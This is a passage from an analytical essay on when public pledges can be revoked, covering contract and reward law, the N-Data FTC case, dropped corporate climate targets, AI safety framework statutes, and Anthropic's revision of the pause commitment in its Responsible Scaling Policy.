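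The two results are compatible. Vanberg's deciders may have ignored their new partners' expectations because someone else had created them. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) compares the two experiments and still calls the overall picture incomplete.

Both experiments test breach, because participants could not write to their partners before the decision to take a promise back. A computer generated the poor odds in the Los Angeles experiment, so the results do not show that a promisor would feel equally free if she had lowered her partner's expectations by announcing a change of mind. A direct test would let the promisor send a cancellation and vary whether the partner had already read the promise, answered it or spent money because of it.

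### Leaders who back down

The promisors in these experiments faced no punishment from anyone outside the game, but political leaders face punishment at home if they threaten another country and then back down. Political scientists call this punishment "audience costs". If it would be severe, foreign governments have more reason to believe the threat.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested for audience costs with experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. He found them in a wide range of conditions, and they increased with the level of escalation. They appeared throughout the population but were especially clear among politically active citizens.

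Voters who penalize a president for backing down from a threat may wish the president had never made it, yet still prefer the retreat to a war. Trager and a co-author point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the political costs of going to war. They therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

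Leaders also promise to stay out of conflicts, which is closer to a company's promise to abstain from something. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) argue that if voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises not to act and then acts. They tested this with a survey experiment, which helps separate a dislike of broken promises from a dislike of weakness, since a president who goes to war after promising not to is inconsistent but unlikely to seem weak.

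These studies, too, are mainly about breach. A president who threatens force if a neighbour is invaded, then does nothing when the invasion comes, has breached his commitment. If he had withdrawn the threat months before the invasion because of new intelligence, he would have revoked it instead. Voters might well be more forgiving of that, but we can't tell from how they penalise a failure to follow through.

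### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Companies' emissions targets are a real-world test with a fixed date. A study in *Nature Climate Change* followed up 1,041 firms that had published targets for 2020. CarbonCopy reports that 9% missed their targets and another 31% had targets that disappeared. At most about 60% can therefore have met them.

*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements did not mention its climate target when 2020 arrived. By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Other firms also postponed their targets, erased them or did both.

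A firm that openly postpones a target amends it, and a firm that announced in 2018 that its 2020 target no longer applied would be revoking it. A firm that silently drops a target does neither, because it doesn't tell the people who read the target. The missing targets therefore look more like unannounced breaches, unless the firms met them without telling anyone.

The firms that missed their 2020 emissions targets seem to have faced few consequences. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of their own research, Jiang, Kim and Lu report no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, and no significant harm through shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental scores.

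Investors may not care about missed targets, or, as Jiang, Kim and Lu suggest, few people may have known about them. The media were more likely to report an outcome if the firm had disclosed it, which gives a firm that has failed a good reason to keep quiet. Only about ninety of the 1,041 firms (nine per cent) failed, so the tests could also have missed a modest reaction.

The record therefore does not show how investors would respond to a company that openly revoked a target two years early. Such a company might even fare worse than one that dropped its target silently, because people would learn from the announcement that there was something to object to. If so, companies have an incentive to stay silent, even though revoking a target early and openly gives everyone else time to adjust.

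Many more companies will face this choice. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

### Why a penalty does not prove a duty

Even if these results show that voters punish a leader for backing down from a threat to invade, they don't show that he had no right to back down. The voters may be judging his competence, or the damage to their country's reputation, rather than any wrong to the people he threatened. He owes the threatened government no duty to invade, and if he did, that government would release him at once, because it wants the threat withdrawn.

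The climate record shows why the opposite inference also fails. Suppose a factory promised its neighbours that it would cut its emissions, and they accepted the promise and turned down a chance to move away. A steady share price would not release the factory from that promise, because it was made to the neighbours, and investors may not even have heard of it.

Reluctance to cancel also does not show that a person lacks the power to cancel. Most of the car buyers who had signed and paid would not switch, even though they knew they could return the car for a full refund. They may have been thinking about courtesy or the trouble the dealer had taken. Those are good reasons not to use the right to cancel, but the buyers still had that right.

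Evidence about ordinary people is more useful when a rule depends on how they would understand a statement, as the English rule on angry resignations does. Researchers could show people an employee's words and ask what they took her to mean. Asking how annoyed they would be if she changed her mind would help much less.

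## The law on withdrawing a company's public pledge

Even if investors and the press ignore a broken pledge, someone could sue to hold the company to it. The outcome would depend largely on what kind of statement the company had made. Courts have long enforced one kind of promise to the public, the offer of a reward.

### Offers of a reward

The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and sued. The company argued that the advertisement was mere puff, that it had promised nothing to anyone in particular, and that she had never told it she accepted.

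The England and Wales Court of Appeal rejected every argument the company made in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892). Lord Justice Lindley thought the company's bank deposit showed that it meant its advertised promise seriously. Lord Justice Bowen explained that a company can make an offer to the whole world, which becomes a contract with each person who performs the condition. He said that person need not give notice of acceptance first, just as someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog doesn't expect the police to write back accepting the offer before they look for the dog.

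Bowen also said that the company was liable to anyone who performed the condition "before it is retracted". It could therefore have withdrawn the advertisement and owed nothing to later users. His words are less helpful to a customer who has used the ball for ten days when the company withdraws. She has not yet performed the condition, though she has already gone to most of the trouble that Lindley thought was enough to support the promise. The company never withdrew its offer, so the court did not have to decide such a case.

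Withdrawing an offer made to the public raises a further problem, because the offeror cannot notify everyone who might act on it. In April 1865 the American secretary of war offered $25,000 for the capture of John Surratt, an alleged accomplice in the murder of President Lincoln, and "liberal rewards" for information. President Johnson revoked the $25,000 offer that November. Five months later Henry Ste. Marie, who was serving in the Pope's army, recognised Surratt among his fellow soldiers and told the American minister in Rome, which led to Surratt's arrest. The government paid Ste. Marie $10,000. He sued for the other $15,000 because he had not heard of the revocation until after the capture.

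In *Shuey, Executor, v. United States* (1875), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Ste. Marie's claim to a government reward for an arrest, mainly because he had supplied information and had not made the arrest himself. The Court added that the claim would have failed anyway, because the government could revoke its offer until somebody accepted it or acted in reliance on it, and it had announced the revocation through the same channel and with the same publicity as the offer. It made no difference that Ste. Marie didn't know about the revocation, because someone who learns of an offer from a public proclamation should know that another proclamation can end it.

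The rule in *Shuey* is hard on a soldier in Italy who had no easy way of following American proclamations, but if the government had to reach every reader, it could never withdraw a public offer. The rule also puts a useful burden on the person revoking, who must give the withdrawal the same publicity as the offer. A company that announces a promise at a press conference and later deletes the web page has not done this, so it would have trouble relying on *Shuey*.

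German law reaches a similar result in a different way. Under section 657 of the German Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 11. Promise of a reward*, a person who publicly offers a reward owes it even to someone who performed the act without having the reward in mind, so the promise binds him without any acceptance. But section 658 lets him revoke it until somebody has performed the act, as long as he announces the revocation in the same way as the promise or by a special announcement. German law thus allows much more time to revoke a public reward than an ordinary notice, which binds its maker on receipt.

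Under that rule, a researcher who has spent three years on a prize problem could lose the prize if the sponsor revoked it a week before she finished. Section 658 lets the sponsor prevent this by waiving the right to revoke. In cases of doubt, setting a period for completing the task counts as a waiver, so a sponsor that offers a prize for a solution "by the end of 2030" has probably given up the right to cancel it in 2029.

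Most corporate pledges are not offers of this kind. A company that announces it will stop using a solvent by 2030 asks its readers for nothing in exchange, so they cannot turn the announcement into a contract by performing a condition.

### Neighbours who relied on the announcement

American courts can also enforce such an announcement through promissory estoppel. The test is in Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow but need not, and H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* gives the text. A promise binds if its maker should reasonably expect it to lead the promisee or a third person to act or hold back, if it does so, and if only enforcement can avoid injustice.

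Suppose a company pledges to stop using a solvent at its factory by 2030, and a couple who live beside the factory turn down a good offer for their house because of the pledge. If the company withdraws the pledge in 2028 and the couple sue, they must first show that it was a promise. "We will stop using this solvent by 2030" is a good candidate for a promise, but "we aim to stop" is a weak one. A notice on the same page that the company may change its policies at any time makes either much weaker.

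The couple must then show that the factory should have expected people to act on what it published. The factory did not need to know their names, but a court may doubt that it should have foreseen house sales when it wrote a sustainability report for shareholders. The couple must also prove that they turned down the offer because of the pledge. Many claims based on a general pledge are likely to fail here, because people often approve of such a pledge without changing what they do, and those who do act on it seldom keep evidence of why.

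Even if the couple prove all this, a court must decide whether enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice, and section 90 allows it to limit the remedy. The court could order the factory to pay for the fall in the value of their house but let it keep using the solvent. People who wanted the solvent gone would then get much less than the factory promised.

Reliance is easier to prove between two businesses. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Drennan v. Star Paving Co* describes a contractor who used a paving company's price in his own bid for a building job, only for the company to refuse to do the work. In 1958 the Supreme Court of California held that his reliance had made the company's offer irrevocable. The court based its decision on the first *Restatement*, which required reliance "of a definite and substantial character". The second *Restatement* drops those words and also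 covers reliance by third persons, which helps people like the couple a little. But they still have nothing like the figure in the contractor's bid to show that they relied on the pledge.

A company can limit the number of reliance claims by revoking its pledge early and prominently, since nobody can reasonably rely on a promise they know the company has withdrawn.

### Promises to charities

Under the second part of section 90, a charitable subscription (a promise to give money to a charity) is binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance". If a company pledges a million dollars to a hospital and withdraws the pledge a month later, the hospital would not have to show that it had relied on the pledge, for example by hiring a nurse or ordering a scanner.

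In a case that predates the rule, Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College money payable thirty days after her death. According to H2O's *Grounds II*, she paid $1,000 of it early, in December 1923, and the college set that aside as a scholarship fund for students preparing for the ministry. In July 1924 she told the college that she repudiated the promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest.

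New York's courts did not then enforce charitable promises unless the donor received something in return. But in 1927 the state's highest court ruled for the college, reasoning that it had implicitly agreed to maintain the fund in Johnston's name when it accepted her first $1,000. Johnston had revoked her promise well before the money was due, but this was too late because the college had already taken on that duty. The argument would have been much harder to make if she had paid nothing in advance.

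The modern rule avoids such reasoning, but Abely (2022) argues in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* that the *Restatement* gives courts conflicting guidance on how much reliance should count. Its wording is part of the difficulty, because it makes a subscription binding "under Subsection (1)". That subsection still requires that only enforcement can avoid injustice, which is hard to judge without looking at what the charity did.

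The law would protect a million-dollar pledge to a hospital more readily than a company's pledge to stop using a solvent that pollutes a town's air. One reason is that the hospital, unlike the readers of a company's pledge, is an identified promisee. The solvent pledge may do more good than many donations, but the rule on charitable subscriptions does not cover it because it is not a subscription.

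### The thousand-dollar licence

In 1994 a working group at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, was writing a standard for Fast Ethernet, a faster way to connect computers in a local network. Its members wanted new equipment to work with old, and several companies had technology that would do this. National Semiconductor announced that if the group chose its version, NWay, it would license the technology for a single payment of $1,000 to anyone who asked. It confirmed this in a letter dated 7 June 1994. The IEEE published a standard containing NWay the following year, and Fast Ethernet came to dominate the market.

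In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by some of its former employees, and gave it a copy of the letter. On 27 March 2002 Vertical wrote to the IEEE to "supersede" National's promise. It offered licences on reasonable terms at its current rates instead, and pursued manufacturers for far more than $1,000. In late 2003 the patents passed to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), a company owned by Vertical's former patent lawyer. N-Data refused requests for a licence on the old terms.

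Vertical revoked the pledge openly, unlike the firms that quietly dropped their climate targets. It wrote to the IEEE, which had received the original promise, and the IEEE posted Vertical's letter online beside National's. Under *Shuey*, that might have been enough against any manufacturer that had neither asked for a licence nor relied on the offer.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, nevertheless acted against N-Data in January 2008, by three votes to two. It alleged both an unfair method of competition and an unfair act or practice. An unfair act or practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008) explains that the IEEE had chosen NWay because of National's promise. Manufacturers then built NWay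 into their products, and by the time Vertical changed the terms, they could no longer switch to an alternative.

The FTC relied on an earlier case against Orkin, a pest-control company that promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and later raised it. But the FTC said that breaking a commitment is not unfair in itself. If National's promise had made no difference to the choice of NWay, or if manufacturers could have protected themselves, the FTC would probably have had no case.

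Under the settlement, N-Data had to offer each manufacturer the $1,000 licence before suing it. If a manufacturer ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but it then had to make a second offer at $35,000. The FTC (2008) noted that its complaint was not a finding that N-Data had broken the law. N-Data did not admit doing so, and no court tested the theory.

The FTC's chairman dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, Majoras (2008) pointed out that other patent holders had changed their letters to the IEEE before 2002, some after the relevant standard had been approved. The IEEE's patent administrator had asked Vertical for specific changes to its letter but had not objected to the removal of the $1,000 price. NWay was an optional part of the standard, no manufacturer had accepted the $1,000 offer until after Vertical's letter appeared, and only one had paid materially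 more than that. She also saw no principle that would stop the FTC from treating any broken commercial promise as unfair competition.

In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the majority did not accept her version of the facts. Even on her version, the lack of early takers does not help N-Data much. A manufacturer that believes it can buy a licence for $1,000 at any time has little reason to hurry, so the delay is consistent with reliance. Her evidence about the other letters is more damaging to the majority's case. If members of the IEEE knew that patent holders sometimes revised their promises, they had some warning that National's might not last.

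The FTC majority expected its theory to have little effect outside the agency, because such a violation was unlikely to support private claims for triple damages in federal court. Kovacic (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, objected that the majority had overlooked claims under state law. If he was right, a company that revoked a pledge could face suits from its competitors as well as a settlement with a regulator.

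### Reliance by a whole market

A manufacturer that had tried to use promissory estoppel against Vertical would have had to prove its own reliance. An engineer who follows a published standard may never have seen the patent holder's letter, and the FTC itself wrote that the industry had relied on National's promise "at least indirectly". Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, proposes to close this gap. ("FRAND" commitments are promises to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.)

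Contreras starts from promissory estoppel and adds a presumption from American securities law. Investors who sue over a false public statement do not always have to prove that they read it, because courts presume that it affected the market price at which they bought. Contreras would likewise presume that everyone in the relevant market relied on a patent pledge. The patent owner could defeat a claim only by showing that the claimant had knowingly rejected the pledge. The pledge would also bind later owners of the patent.

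The deadline for revocation would then fall close to publication. Vertical probably could not have shown that every maker of network equipment had rejected National's promise, so its 2002 letter would have failed even without FTC action. Contreras told Patent Progress (2013) that the market should be able to rely on these promises without lawyers twisting contract or antitrust law "into doctrinal pretzels".

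Contreras's (2015) account of why companies make patent pledges supports the presumption that the market relied on them. He describes how patent owners promise not to block a standard so that others will adopt it and spend money building on it. In 2011, for example, Google, Facebook, Bank of America and others began work on a specification for stopping forged e-mail. Contributors signed a promise not to enforce their patents against anyone who used it, because they expected to gain more from its spread than from royalties. A company that publishes a promise to make a whole market rely on it has weak grounds to object when a court presumes that the market did.

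In *The FRAND Contract*, Sidak points to a simpler solution in contract law, since courts have already held that a patent owner's commitment to a standards body is a contract that manufacturers can enforce as intended beneficiaries. This covers many pledges made inside such bodies, though Contreras thinks some are too indeterminate to enforce as contracts. It is less useful for the e-mail pledge, because only the contributor signs it and there may be no contract for a beneficiary to enforce.

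A different objection is that the comparison with share prices is loose, because engineers don't learn of patent pledges through a price, as investors who have read nothing can learn about a company. The pledge may instead reach them through the standard, since the engineers who wrote it chose NWay because of National's promise and every later user inherited their choice. This reply does not work for a pledge that nobody has acted on. If a company promises not to enforce a patent and withdraws the promise a week later, before any competitor has changed a design, the presumption protects competitors who never relied on the promise.

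Patent owners might also stop making pledges if they could not withdraw them. This risk is probably small for companies that sell products, since they profit from wide adoption, but greater for companies that rely on licence fees. Contreras notes that companies relying on licence fees already tend to avoid standards bodies whose rules would sharply reduce the value of their patents.

The theory also requires a market that invests because of the pledge. Patent pledges have such a market almost by design. But a pledge to cut emissions or pause a research programme may matter far more to people outside the industry, who make no investment that a court could presume.

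### Statements that mislead

Law on misleading statements can help people who have not relied on a pledge enough to claim promissory estoppel, but it protects them more from false information than from changes of plan. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a detergent maker prints "free of palm oil from 2028" on its boxes. The claim is deceptive if the company never meant to make the change, because it misrepresents the company's intentions. It also becomes deceptive if the company drops the plan in 2026 but keeps printing the claim.

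Neither description fits a company that sincerely meant its promise, then announced that it had dropped the plan and changed the boxes. A customer who paid extra in 2025 because of the promise may feel cheated, but the company told her the truth about its plans. The same was true of National's 1994 promise. Majoras observed that nobody accused National of deceiving the IEEE's members, and the majority based its case on unfairness.

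Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can usually defeat an investor's private claim about a forward-looking statement, such as a statement of its plans, if it attached meaningful warnings or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. The act creates no duty to update such statements, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether the general law against securities fraud does. Some accept a narrow duty when a statement is still influencing investors and later events have made it misleading. The Seventh Circuit judges a statement only by what was true when the company made it.

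That dispute is about companies that change their plans without telling investors. Even a court that recognises the duty requires only that the company disclose the change, and a company that openly revokes its target has already done so.

Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to be bound by. This applies only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational, and the breach is likely to affect what the average consumer buys. Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, adds a rule on claims about future environmental performance. A company that wants to advertise "climate neutral by 2040" needs clear, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress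 regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

The expert's reports would make it harder for a company to quietly drop an advertised target, because they would show that work had stopped. The company would not have to keep the target, though. If it abandons its plan, it must stop making the claim, but it can then emit as much as other laws allow.

### Changing an AI safety framework

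Some AI developers have published frameworks describing what they will do if their models become dangerous, including pledges to pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish such a framework and comply with it. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

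A developer in California is therefore in much the same position as Cohen's sovereign, who is bound by a law until he repeals it. If the developer's framework contains a promise to pause and it carries on regardless, it violates the act. It complies if it first removes the promise and explains why, even if the explanation is unconvincing. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but someone who relied on the old version cannot sue under these provisions to restore it.

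SB 53 seems to let a developer change its framework up to 30 days before telling the public, which is a weakness. In *Shuey*, by contrast, the government had published its revocation months before Ste. Marie came forward. If a model is close to the threshold for a pause, the public might learn of the withdrawn promise only after the developer has passed that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish material changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must record how and why they have changed their framework, and give the European Commission's AI Office access to an update within five business days of confirming it.

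The European code also requires a revised framework to remain at least state of the art. A signatory that deleted a promise to pause would have to be ready to argue that the remaining framework still met that standard. This is harder than giving a reason for the change, but how much harder depends on what other developers promise. If they all dropped their pledges to pause, the state of the art might no longer include such a pledge.

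## Pause and threshold pledges by AI developers

An AI developer that has promised to pause when its models become too dangerous can usually rewrite the promise before that happens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a promise in September 2023 and replaced it with a much narrower one in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models at a higher level need stricter safeguards. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It planned to define the levels above ASL-3 later.

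Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It used "scaling" to mean increasing a model's capabilities, whether through more computing power or better methods.

Under its pledge, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities every three months and each time the model's effective computing power quadrupled. It designed the tests to give a warning somewhat before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training it and investigate. Training could resume if the tests proved too cautious or once the safeguards were in place.

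Some of Anthropic's duties applied from the first day. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during one. It also wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

Anthropic expected the policy to "evolve over time", and its board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic had to publish each change before implementing it. It expected most changes to be small, but could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

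A broader exception later replaced the emergency one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote from the policy's first major revision, and the same footnote appears in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. Under this footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

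Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise shortly before it would have mattered. In 2023 it promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped this commitment as needlessly complex on 31 March 2025 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models in May, so anyone waiting for the ASL-4 tests had at most two months' warning. The update that removed the commitment partly offset the loss by adding a new threshold for more serious weapons development.

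### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Two conditional promises to delay survive in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

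- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

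Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a reckless rival. The 2023 pledge would have required a pause in that situation too, which is when pausing would have hurt Anthropic most.

| Version | Promise to pause or delay | When Anthropic must publish a change | Allowance for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause whenever safeguards lag behind capabilities | Before implementing it | Extreme emergency only, in consultation with governments |
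| 2.2 (May 2025) | Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | Before it takes effect | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only if clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals are safe | On or before the day it takes effect | Part of the promise itself |

Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant change to the policy so far. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gives others nothing to rely on.

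### Whether Anthropic had reached the trigger

If a model had already triggered the pause requirement when Anthropic changed the policy, the change would have been an attempt to escape a duty that had already taken effect. The published record suggests that no model had triggered it, although two episodes came close.

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards. It had promised to pause training only if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. These were ready, so it could continue training.

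The second concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

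The admission matters because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. A stricter judge might therefore have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining the risk that its models would pursue harmful goals and how it had reduced that risk, but it would not have led automatically to a pause. The same day, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of what such a case would include.

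In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", meaning ASL-4 and above. It probably had not reached them, but outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and decided what they showed. A manufacturer that promises to close a production line when orders fall below a thousand can show an auditor its order book, whereas even Anthropic's own staff could not always tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

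### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its post, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth and away from regulating AI. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the highest standard of security against theft by states as "currently not possible".

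Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 was that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

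Competition is a serious reason not to pause, but how serious depends on how much the careful developer adds to the danger. If Anthropic is one of the leaders, its next model may push rivals to go faster, and pausing would then do more good than the competition argument assumes. If the promised safeguards are impossible, that is a better reason to change them than to drop the pause. A company that promised not to build something until it is safe is still bound by that promise when making it safe proves hard.

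Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises "that people relied upon" and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He thinks a company should say from the start if its commitment depends on what others do. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision within Anthropic but did not work there when it made the pledge, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that stated goals are better. He also sees the revision as a natural development of a policy that Anthropic had always called a living document. Mowshowitz thinks this description is misleading, though he concedes that Anthropic had "technically" reserved the right to change its mind.

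He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, since quietly abandoning the promise just before a release would have been worse. The main practical argument for allowing revocation before a trigger is that it encourages this openness. If a company can never withdraw a promise it no longer means to keep, it has a reason to leave the promise on its website and hope nobody tests it, as some companies did with their climate targets.

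Mowshowitz also reports that almost nobody, even among the critics, wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but added that people who break promises should still be held to account. These two judgments are consistent if the pledge created a duty that stronger reasons outweighed. A doctor who breaks a promise to attend a friend's wedding because of an emergency has acted rightly but still owes the friend an apology. If Anthropic had simply exercised a right to revoke its pledge, it would not owe anyone an apology.

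### Guiding Principle 10 as a test

The International Law Commission lists three factors for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary: the commitment's terms, reliance on it, and a fundamental change of circumstances. These factors apply only to states, but they can help settle this disagreement.

The policy's terms mostly favour Anthropic, because every version included a procedure for changing it and nobody who read the whole document could have thought it fixed. The best counterargument is that in 2023 Anthropic expected changes to be small and described a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, so a reader could fairly conclude that it would not remove the central promise in ordinary times. This argument was weaker by 2025, because version 2.2 placed no such limit on the board's power to amend and warned that a rival's conduct might lead Anthropic to lower its safeguards.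 Someone who first relied on the policy in 2023 therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who first relied on it in 2025.

The terms also required Anthropic to update the public policy before any change took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the public could have had at most a few hours' notice. By contrast, Rwanda had to give a year's notice when it withdrew its declaration to the African Court.

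Others clearly responded to the pledge, but it is less clear that they lost anything as a result. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. It also thinks such policies informed the laws on AI frameworks in California and New York. A company that publishes a pledge to influence what others do would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen their reliance on it.

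Waldock's answer to Fitzmaurice in the drafting of the treaty rules applies to the rival developers, who followed Anthropic by publishing policies of their own and can revise those policies too. The legislators lost nothing, since their laws remain. Employees have a stronger case against revocation. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause cannot get that job back. People who saw less need to campaign for strict laws because a leading company had bound itself also have a stronger case, although they would struggle to prove what their campaigning would have achieved.

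The third factor counts against Anthropic. A fundamental change must be unforeseen, and Anthropic had foreseen nearly all of this. In 2023 it wrote about the danger of a "race to the bottom" and said it would not use its rivals' risks to excuse its own. It warned that complying with higher levels might require technical breakthroughs, and it promised to prepare its finances for a pause. In 2026 it said it had recognised from the start that a single company would probably be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards, and that it had hoped governments would help by then. The failure of that hope is not the kind of change that releases a state from a commitment.

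The revocation was probably not arbitrary, because Anthropic had reserved the power to amend, followed a public procedure and gave reasons that sensible people could accept. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the reserved power to amend. If Anthropic had published the same promise without an amendment clause, its reasons would have looked much like those of a state that regrets its undertaking. The lack of notice is hard to defend, since Anthropic described no emergency that required the change to take effect at once.

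### Promises by OpenAI and at the Seoul summit

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a different kind of pledge in its 2018 Charter. It was concerned that the last stage of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

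OpenAI's promise resembles the example of the manufacturer that promises a small competitor to leave the market. It would benefit a particular rival, which could accept it, rely on it or release OpenAI from it. But nobody knows which rival that is until the trigger occurs, and OpenAI decides whether a project shares its values and cares enough about safety. The Charter has no amendment procedure. On Stair's view, OpenAI could therefore be bound more tightly than Anthropic was, but the conditions leave so much to judgment that OpenAI might never have to admit they had been met.

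OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks, is closer to Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such a clause works like a treaty notice that names the event that will cancel it. A company that uses the clause is not revoking its pledge, because the pledge already contained that limit when people read it.

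Sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly.

Anthropic's amendment clause applies to its own policy, not to the promise it made in Seoul alongside other companies, with governments as hosts. Version 3.0 therefore arguably left the Seoul promise in place. This may make little practical difference, since the promise is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it and give its reasons.

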